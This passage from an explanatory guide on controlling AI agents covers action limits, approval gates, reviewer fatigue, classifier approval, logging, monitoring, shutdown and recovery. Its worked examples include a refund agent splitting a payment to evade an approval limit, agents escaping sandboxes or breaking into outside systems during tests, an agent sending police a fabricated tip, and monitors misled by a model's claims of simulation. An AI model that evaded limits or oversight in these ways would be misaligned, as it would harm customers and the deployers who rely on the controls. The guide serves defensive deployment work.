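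Other defences that restrict an agent's actions varied widely in how much they reduced task completion. DRIFT cut the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which restricts tool calls, and ROPE, which tracks where values came from, lowered completion by at most 7 percentage points. Some of the researchers who ran these tests also developed ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation. CaMeL may reduce completion less with stronger models than those tested, since its planning model has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data.

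Open-ended tasks were much easier to attack. On GPT-4o-mini without any defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. "Handle this customer's email" is about as open as a request can be, but the shop can make it much more specific by deciding beforehand which few actions an email may lead to.

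Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose the most performance under such limits. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The planning model can't see the screen, so its program has to cover everything that might appear. The average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

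Even then, an attacker could steer the agent down a branch the program already contained. A typical program closes any cookie notice it finds, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice in an advertisement. Clicking it led to a site the attacker controlled. Policies on data help little here because a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning. This is a good reason to give the refund agent a refund tool rather than let it click through the shop's administration pages.

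### The refund agent, redesigned

With these limits, the shop would handle a refund email as follows.

1. Before any model runs, the code matches the sender's address to a customer and finds her orders. If there is no match, the email goes to staff.
2. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with an order number, one of six types of request, and whether the customer reports a fault.
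3. The code checks that the order belongs to the sender, applies the 30-day rule and calculates the refund from the order record.
4. If the order's total refunds stay within £100 and the agent is under its daily cap, the code returns the money to the original card, using a credential that works only for this order.
5. Another model writes the reply. It sees the item, the decision and the amount, but not the email. The code sends the reply to the address on the order, without links or images.

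Someone who forges a customer's email address can at most cause a refund to that customer's own card. The man who complained angrily about the courier gets a civil reply because the model that writes it never receives his insults. The design satisfies Meta's rule if the checks in code count as reliable validation. They probably do for payments, although they can't verify that the lid is cracked.

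The agent can no longer help a customer who writes from a new address or whose original card has expired. It can't offer £5 for a late parcel, deal with a gift someone else ordered, or answer two questions in one email. Its apology can't mention that the kettle was a wedding present. Staff have to handle all these cases.

It is also no longer an agent in the strict sense, because ordinary code now chooses the steps and the models only read and write.

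### Whether a limited agent is still worth having

Critics of tight limits argue that they remove the flexibility that made an agent attractive. The shop can estimate how much it would lose by limiting its refund agent. Suppose the original agent could finish 4,750 of the 5,000 emails a month and the redesigned one 4,000. Staff would then have to answer 750 more emails a month, which would take 50 hours at four minutes each. The redesigned agent would still save most of the staff time that the original did, because the models would still do the tedious work of reading messy emails and writing polite replies. Letting the agent choose its own steps saved much less time, since most refund emails need the same steps.

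The objection is stronger for programming and research, where nobody can list the necessary steps beforehand. A coding agent that had to ask for access to each file would be nearly useless. It is better to give such agents wide freedom in a place where damage is easy to undo, such as a sandbox with a copy of the code and no live credentials, and to control strictly what leaves it. If the agent deletes files there, the company loses only the time it takes to make another copy.

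### Why permissions grow

Even well-designed limits tend to loosen. Blocking an agent's action causes immediate trouble for the customer and the employee who has to step in, while an unnecessary permission usually causes none for months. Staff therefore ask for more access far more often than less. NIST lists this "entitlements creep" among the old problems that agents make worse. Many deployments also start with too much access, because a broad access key that never expires is often the fastest way to get a demonstration working.

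At the shop, the manager might raise the limit to £250 for the Christmas rush and forget to lower it in January. In spring, somebody might add a tool for goodwill payments, and in summer the marketing team might connect the agent to product reviews, which anyone can write. Each change is reasonable alone, but together they give strangers a new way to influence larger payments. The number of possible pairs of tools also grows faster than the number of tools, since four tools make 6 pairs and twelve make 66.

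If every exception had an end date, the Christmas limit would have come back down automatically. The shop can use its logs to decide which permanent permissions to cut. If the agent hasn't called a tool for three months, the shop can remove that tool, and if no legitimate refund has exceeded £70, it can lower the limit to £80. Some of these cuts will be mistakes, but the shop will find out quickly because somebody will complain.

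## Requiring approval before an action

The shop had an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a person or an automatic check allows it. The employee who approved the £240 mixer refund wasn't careless. She needed to know that the agent had already obtained three smaller refunds, but her screen didn't show them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

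### The parts of an approval gate

Ordinary code should decide which actions need approval. If the model decides when to ask, a misjudgement that leads to a bad action can also lead the agent not to ask. The shop's trigger is the £100 limit. Other useful triggers are a second refund on the same order, a new recipient, or any irreversible action.

The reviewer needs to see what the action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus, in its default setting, asked users to approve actions without giving any context. Showing the raw command may not help. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. For the mixer, a good approval screen would show the order, the price,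 all earlier refunds, the policy passage and the customer's email.

This information should come from the tool request and the shop's records. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) recommend in *Approve What, Exactly?* that trusted code build the whole display except for one box, which holds the agent's explanation and is labeled as untrusted.

The approver should know the returns policy and be free to refuse. The agent must also not be able to produce the approval itself. If staff approved refunds by replying to an email in the inbox the agent reads, a customer could send "Approved, Emma" and perhaps get the money.

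A refusal has to block the effect of an action as well as the particular request, because the agent may try to get the same result another way. The shop's code should therefore freeze all refunds on an order while one request is waiting for approval, and keep them frozen if an employee refuses it.

An unanswered request should normally count as refused. If nobody answers within a day, the code can pass the request to another employee, but it shouldn't make the payment. For actions that are easy to reverse, a short countdown during which a person can cancel may be enough.

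Finally, the approval has to apply to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already require this for many online payments. The payer sees the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. Their system stores the tool request and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the request changes. The approver's phone signs the digest, and the system runs only the stored request. Each approval expires and works only once, so nobody can reuse the approval for one £240 refund to issue another.

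This isn't quite enough. In the mixer case, the smaller refunds went out between the request and the approval, so the code should have repeated its checks just before paying.

### Approving an action, a plan or a release

Approving every action becomes tedious when a task has dozens of steps, so some agents ask the user to approve a plan instead. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes Plan Mode in Claude Code, which lets the user edit and approve the intended steps before the agent carries them out. People seem to read plans more critically than single requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap may arise because a first plan is more often wrong than a routine command.

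Approving an agent's plan controls what the agent does only if code holds any step that departs from the plan. But experienced developers tend to assume that the plan shows what the agent will do, according to a study cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

Approval of a release covers a whole version of the agent: its model, instructions, tools and limits. The approval should lapse when any of these changes. Once someone has tested the version and allowed it into use, the agent performs thousands of actions that nobody reviews. This matters most for the shop's small refunds.

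A person is "in the loop" if they approve each action beforehand, and "on the loop" if they watch the agent work and can intervene. Shop staff are in the loop for refunds above £100. For smaller refunds they are on the loop at best, and on a Saturday evening they aren't watching at all. Watching works only if the person can react before the harm is done, so it can't prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

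As Claude Code users gain experience, they tend to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched to stepping in when something goes wrong, but some may just be tired of approving each action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, software practitioners described approving familiar prompts out of fatigue and time pressure.

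### Which actions to hold

A review is worth its cost when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it goes ahead, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a large American retailer runs a similar agent. An action has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and would then cost $2,000, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. The review saves 0.005 × $2,000 × 0.6 = $6 on average. If a reviewer costs $36 an hour, it is worth spending up to ten minutes.

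The kitchen shop can use the formula to set its limit. If a two-minute review costs 60p, 1% of refunds are wrong and staff catch 60% of errors, review saves more than it costs, on average, when a wrong refund would lose the shop more than £0.60 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6) = £100. If the agent improved and only 0.2% of refunds were wrong, the limit would rise to £500. L should be the loss that remains after any recovery. Deleting a file with a good backup may therefore need no review, but even an inexpensive action may need one if nobody can reverse it.

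The formula leaves out the cost of refusing good actions. If the retailer's reviewers refused 5% of good actions and each mistake cost $40 in delay and apologies, the expected cost of each review would rise by about $2.

The other limit is the reviewers' workload. If the retailer's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, reviewing each one for 30 seconds takes nearly 17 hours, more than two full-time jobs. Thirty seconds is also too short to read an order and check it against the policy. If the retailer holds only the 3% of actions that are large or irreversible, a reviewer can spend five minutes on each of those 60 in five hours. Monitoring and limits in code are then the only controls on the other 1,940.

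Holding fewer actions may also raise d, because reviewers get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. No people took part, and the result largely follows from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation explains how extra review could make a system less safe but isn't evidence that it does.

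Turan also had an LLM play three different reviewers and label the same 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these did, but the gap is a good reason to write down the conditions that require approval instead of asking each employee to hold whatever seems risky.

### How many errors reviewers catch

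People often accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, a problem familiar long before LLMs. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing when they have to take over.

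Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, and 97% according to its August post. These rates don't establish automation bias, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces this kind of review.

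Independent experiments have produced higher catch rates. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible checks didn't reveal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry spent a simulated day with an assistant that tried seven things they hadn't asked for, such as reading their bank transactions. Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, with 20 volunteers using each.

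| Experiment | What reviewers had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code defects that passed the visible checks | 39% (28 of 71 fixed) |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions beyond the assigned task | 59.6% |
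| Hossain and colleagues, combined effects shown | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 76% |

One likely reason for the spread is that unsafe actions were more common in some studies than in others. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were 7 of Yan's 18 actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command. Errors in real work are rarer still. The 60% in the retailer's calculation may therefore be far too high for a long stream of routine requests. The $6 benefit of a review falls to $1.36 at 13.6% and to 50 cents at 5%.

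Reviewers can't easily tell when they have missed something. In 79% of the failed tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues examined, the programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done more than the compulsory check, but often they had only rerun a supplied example or told the agent to check its own code. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Yan's participants also felt in control whichever approval system they used, including the one that blocked the least.

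Better tools for inspecting an agent's work can add to this false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), as summarised by Hossain and colleagues, an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing a browsing agent on websites with manipulative designs. According to the same summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid some of the manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

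Many people respond to constant approval requests by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions in advance. Anthropic found that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had a rule that was nearly equivalent.

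### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most of these requests. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Like the guard models that check text for toxic content, it is a second model that can block the first. Anthropic describes how it handles an action:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without the classifier.
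2. For most other actions, the classifier makes a quick decision to allow or block, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If that decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time writing out its reasoning first. Its second decision is final.
4. A blocked agent receives the reason and may try a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead.

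The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. The software removes the agent's explanations and most of what the agent has read, so a persuasive explanation or an instruction hidden in a web page cannot directly influence the decision.

On 10,000 real tool requests from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At that lower rate, the two stages would block about eight harmless actions a day among the retailer's 2,000. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

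In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers stopped. Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% still got through. An independent stress test from April, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, particularly because file edits inside a project skip the classifier. The test predates some of Anthropic's improvements.

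Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose manual approval for riskier work.

So the classifier is probably better than a bored person at catching obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't claim that it's better than a careful person, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The shop has less use for such a classifier than a programmer does, because code can check a refund against the price paid without having to judge what somebody meant.

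### Who is responsible for a bad approval

Several official frameworks recommend human checkpoints, with good reason. The person approving an action may know that the customer phoned yesterday, or remember what they meant by a vague instruction. Anthropic's classifier makes mistakes in such cases. Yan's participants had no training, but they stopped about six in ten of the unwanted actions that would otherwise have gone ahead.

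Critics answer that approval often shifts the blame without reducing the harm. Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies leave nearly all oversight to users while giving them almost no means to do it, and that long use of these systems weakens the skills oversight requires. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to a user isn't enough to establish meaningful responsibility.

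Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results to judge, while an agent asks for permission partway through a plan that the user has to keep in mind. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, since people seldom read them closely and may trust the system more because they exist. They don't expect better training to make oversight unnecessary either. If developers train models on approvals from tired people, the models may learn to produce whatever is easiest to approve.

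Their evidence on lost skills is too indirect to fully support their argument. Much of it comes from people's own reports, or from other activities such as writing essays with an LLM. They don't want to abolish human review, though. Their main complaint is about the conditions in which people do it, and the experiments support that complaint.

A deployer can test an approval gate by asking whether a careful employee could have spotted the error with the information and time available. The employee who approved the mixer refund could not have. The fault lies with whoever designed the screen, even though the log shows her name next to the £240, and the shop shouldn't count her approval as protection against double refunds.

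### Making reviews more effective

Showing reviewers the combined effect of an action has the best support. The fullest screen tested by Hossain and colleagues showed the user's original instruction, the exact request and a sentence describing the effect, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The unsafe approval rate was 24% with this screen, compared with 55% with a short description. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, since a plain log of the same facts in time order lowered the rate to 32.5%. The remaining difference could be chance. The fullest screen also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and reduced approvals of legitimate requests from 92% to 86%.

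The evidence for asking less often is mixed. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests a long run of requests does harm. In Yan's experiment, however, people who could set standing rules saw about 11 requests instead of 18 and blocked fewer of the unwanted actions, roughly 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Cutting the number of requests probably helps in a long shift, but only if the rules correctly decide the cases people are no longer asked about.

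Automatic checks can take over the parts of a review that need no judgement. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89% of 120 violations, and when the researchers let it block actions, one agent carried out 5% of unsafe effects, down from 43%. The shop's rule that total refunds can't exceed the price is a much simpler automatic check.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers notice. This would give the retailer its own rough estimate of d. If staff caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and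 the hidden defect. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most. The code must also ensure that approving a planted request triggers no action.

For the largest payments, a second reviewer could catch errors that the first one misses. If each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. But two employees who see the same incomplete screen will miss the same things, and each may rely on the other. The experiments described here all tested people reviewing alone, so they don't show how much of that gain would remain. The second reviewer should at least check the order record separately, before seeing the first one's decision.

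Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation too, and warn against giving the job to anyone who benefits from approval. They also recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage careful reading. If the shop's manager judges staff by how many complaints they resolve the same day, the reviewer is under the same pressure that led the agent to split the refund.

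## Monitoring, stopping and recovering

Shop staff approve refunds above £100 in advance. They can only find mistakes in smaller refunds and in all the replies afterwards, so they depend on what the agent's software has recorded. For the £240 mixer, a list of payments would show that the shop paid twice but not why.

### What the log has to contain

A useful log lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct what the agent did and what it had read at the time. For each run, the shop should record the model version, the system instructions and the limits in force. For each step, it should record the full context, the tool request with its input values, the result, the identity the agent used and any approval. The example below shows how such a log might look for the mixer, next to an ordinary application log of the same events.

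| Time | Agent log | Ordinary application log |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 18:40:02 | Run 8812 starts, with the model version, instructions version 14, the £100 limit and the customer's email | Email received |
| 18:40:06 | The refund agent requests order 21153. Result: one mixer, £240, no earlier refund | Order 21153 read |
| 18:40:11 | It searches the policies for "faulty item". Result: the passage on faulty goods | Search completed |
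| 18:40:15 | It requests a refund of £240. Result: in a queue for staff approval | Refund request queued |
| 18:40:19 to 18:40:31 | It requests three refunds of £80. Result each time: paid, no approval needed | Three refunds of £80 paid |
| Monday 09:12 | An employee approves the £240. The entry includes what her screen showed | Refund of £240 paid |

An investigator couldn't tell from the ordinary log whether the customer had asked for instalments, a programmer had introduced a bug or the agent had split the refund itself. The agent log shows that the first £80 request came straight after the message about the queue. It also shows that the agent was using version 14 of the instructions, the first to contain the manager's line about resolving complaints the same day.

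The manager's line may therefore be the cause, and the shop can use the saved context to test this. It can run the model from the step before the first £80 request, 100 times with the line and 100 times without, and compare how often the model splits the refund. Anthropic used this method, called resampling, to study incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

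The log can include any reasoning the model writes, but that reasoning may be false, like the PocketOS agent's confession. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

Ordinary code should write the log, and the agent should have no tool that can change it. The shop can't rely on its model provider to keep this log. Anthropic lets companies export transcripts of Claude Code sessions, but The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) points out that the export omits local settings, hooks (programs that run automatically at set points) and anything done with another company's model. A provider's record of the mixer case would omit Monday's approval, because no model took part in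 it.

### Checks on the records

| Check | Speed | What it could catch at the shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Under a second | Refunds that exceed an order's price | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Alert on unusual volume or sequence | Minutes to days | Twice as many refunds as usual | A few wrong refunds on a normal day |
| Second model that reads transcripts | Seconds if it runs live, weeks if it runs later | A promise that contradicts the policy | Cases in which the first model's reasoning misleads it |
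| Person who reads a sample | Days to weeks | A correct reply that nobody could understand | Most rare failures |

Of these checks, only a fixed rule is both fast and completely predictable, but an agent may find a route the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

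Volume alerts need a threshold. The shop refunds about £1,400 a day. If that is 40 refunds of £35 each, and they arrive independently, chance alone would typically move the daily count by about 6 either way (√40). An alert at 60 refunds a day would rarely go off by chance, but would go off on the first day of a fault that doubled the number of refunds. It would miss three extra refunds on a Saturday evening. A lower threshold would catch smaller faults but cause more false alarms.

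Alerts also tend to miss misuse that resembles normal work. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber's alerts never fired when an attacker used Fireworks AI's valid credentials to read driver's licence data that Uber had shared with the company.

The order of events can reveal more than their number. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of an agent that installs a package, looks up a credential and sends a request to an outside address. Each step looks ordinary on its own, so a monitor has to examine the whole sequence. The shop could set an alert for any refund on an order that already has one waiting for approval.

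A second model can read far more transcripts than staff can. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then read those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

An earlier, smaller search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which models had also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, and discovered an incident from January in it. Even a perfect review of the 141,000 transcripts would have missed the incident, because it was not in them.

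Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied most closely. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, though it built them after the incidents. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. A deployer that uses a second model to monitor an agent should probably have it judge the agent's actions separately from the agent's explanation.

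These checks work only when somebody runs them. On 18 July a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, which Anthropic was testing on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police an invented witness account of an unsolved murder. Anthropic found the message in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026)). It disclosed the case on 9 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026)). The tip never reached investigators because the police system had flagged it as spam. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

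### How much a clean sample proves

Reading a random sample measures average quality well but can't reliably rule out rare failures. Suppose reviewers give the shop's replies an average of 4.6 out of 5. If one reply in 1,000 revealed a stranger's address and scored 1, the average would fall by less than 0.004.

Now suppose staff check n independent cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

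(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Clean cases | Failure rate could still be | Failures in 5,000 emails a month |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 75 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every two months |

Staff who read 200 replies a month will need 15 months to reach 3,000. The provider may well have replaced the model by then, in which case the count has to start again. A single failure among the n cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n.

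The formula also assumes that reviewners notice every failure. If they catch only 60%, the bound becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5/n, so 3,000 apparently clean cases still allow a failure rate of up to 1 in 600. The sample also has to resemble the cases the agent will handle later. Three thousand honest complaints give almost no evidence of how it would handle an email written to deceive it.

Staff will usually find more rare failures by reading the cases most likely to go wrong, such as every order with two refunds. They can't use those cases to estimate the overall failure rate, though, so the shop also needs a small random sample.

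### The WorkOS incident

WorkOS sells login and access software to developers. In October 2026, an AI agent copied customer records from one of WorkOS's internal sales tools. The agent belonged to an outside security researcher, so WorkOS hadn't deployed it, but the case shows in unusual detail how a company notices and responds to an agent's actions. The dates come from WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026).

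| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 October | The agent first accessed the tool |
| 30 October | It retrieved records in bulk. Afterwards an employee noticed unusually high usage of a connected system, and WorkOS cut off public access to the tool |
| 30–31 October | WorkOS revoked or replaced credentials and restricted access to all its internally developed tools |
| 2 November | It disclosed the incident and began notifying customers |
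| 3–5 November | The researcher came forward, and a forensics firm checked the evidence against WorkOS's logs |
| 6 November | WorkOS published its findings |

WorkOS identified four gaps. The tool was reachable from the internet, it accepted a predictable password meant for local development, it didn't limit the rate of requests, and monitoring detected the activity too late. The company had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls but hadn't yet moved this one.

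The agent had access for five days before an employee happened to spot it in a different system. A rate limit would have given her more time. WorkOS hasn't published the number of records, but at 100 records an hour, copying 10,000 would take more than four days. The Indian organisations in the CERT-In disclosure were in a worse position, since CERT-In said they could not have detected the access on their own.

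WorkOS's first account was right about most of the data but misleading about the cause. Its notice of 2 November, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), described an AI-assisted attack tool and referred readers to reports about criminal and state-linked intrusions. Four days later the company said that the agent had escaped from the researcher's test environment and that nobody had meant any harm. It also said that a few of the support messages contained the email addresses of its customers' own users. It was better to publish early and correct the account later, because waiting for the full explanation would have delayed the warning.

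The logs could confirm which requests the agent made, but the claim that the researcher deleted the data still depends on the researcher's word. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), which draws partly on a report by BleepingComputer, adds that neither side has publicly explained how the agent escaped. WorkOS now regularly tests its own systems with ARTEX, the attack framework the agent was running on.

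### How much companies can see

There seems to be no careful survey from 2026 of how many deployers can see what their agents do. EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents exceed their scope, but this doesn't show how many can monitor their agents, because those that saw no such behavior may have had no logs.

The best evidence on monitoring coverage comes from two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have large security teams, and both had less complete coverage than they thought. In March, OpenAI said that its monitor missed less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic. Bot Mutiny reports that outside testers later estimated that about 10% of eligible internal traffic had probably gone unmonitored from May to July. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different traffic, so the gap may not be a hundredfold. An ordinary deployer should check its own coverage, for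 instance by comparing the refunds in the agent's log with those on the payment company's statement. Any refund the agent issued that is missing from its log shows a gap in coverage.

### Stopping an agent

The off switch, like the refund limit, belongs in the shop's own code. Someone has to be authorized to use it at any time, including nights and weekends. Stopping the refund agent takes four steps.

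1. The code stops starting new runs and rejects further tool requests.
2. Staff withdraw the agent's credentials, in case something can still use them outside that code.
3. They freeze work that is already waiting, such as scheduled emails and refunds in the approval queue.
4. They save the logs and the agent's memory before anyone changes the system.

The third step is easy to forget. If the shop had noticed the split refund on Sunday and only paused the agent, the £240 request would have stayed in the queue, and the employee could still have approved it on Monday.

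Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. If the code halts after the payment company has sent a £38 refund but before the refund is logged, the agent will find no record of it when it restarts and will pay again. If the code halts after the agent has emailed the customer to promise a refund but before the payment, the customer won't receive the money. The safest place to stop is usually between complete actions, and the code should compare its records with the payment company's before the agent restarts. But if an agent is deleting files, staff should stop it immediately and repair the half-finished work later.

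Agents also need a way to stop themselves. In the January incident that Anthropic found late, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The refund agent should have a tool that hands a case to staff and ends the run.

A stopped agent also leaves work undone. The shop gets about 167 emails a day, and at four minutes each, staff would need about 11 hours to answer them. A shop without enough staff for that will hesitate to stop the agent, so it should decide in advance which emails can wait.

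In October Cursor, the company whose coding tool PocketOS used, disabled services after an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI and eventually reached some of Cursor's internal systems. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the company went "well beyond what the evidence required", which disrupted some features, and restored each service when it was safe. That was reasonable because Cursor didn't yet know how far the attacker had got. The attacker also used a stolen credential to publish a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which up to 5,000 users may have received in the 11 hours before Cursor removed it.

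### Repairing the damage

Recovering deleted or altered data requires a backup that the agent can't reach. PocketOS's backups were in the volume that its agent deleted. Backups should therefore be in a separate account where none of the agent's credentials work. The shop should also keep backups for longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed. If it keeps them for three days and finds a fault after five, every copy may contain the damage. A practice restore is the only good way to find out whether a backup works.

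A payment or an email can't be undone that way. The shop can ask the mixer's buyer to return £240, but she may have spent it. If the agent has wrongly told customers they have 60 days to return goods, the shop can write to them with the correct limit, and it may decide to honour the 60 days for anyone who relied on the promise. Staff can search the log for every other customer who received the same wrong answer.

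An outside model may refuse to help investigate an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that this happened at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into it during a test. Hugging Face's staff had to switch to GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, to analyse the attack. This also kept the attacker's data in-house. A deployer that plans to use a model for such work should try it on an old incident first.

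Before restarting the refund agent, the shop should run the saved mixer case through the corrected version many times, since one success would prove little. After the restart, it can hold all the agent's refunds for approval for a few days and then raise the limit in steps.

The people affected need to know quickly what happened and what they can do about it. Cursor sent administrators a list of the keys to replace and asked the services that had issued them to revoke them. A list like that is much more useful than a general warning to be careful. The law may also require a report to a regulator.

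After a breach, a company sometimes can't tell whom to warn. When the Fireworks AI breach exposed chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, most of the transcripts couldn't be traced to anyone, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). Removing names had probably partly protected those users, but it also prevented Notion from contacting them about anything private they had typed.

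### What the records cost

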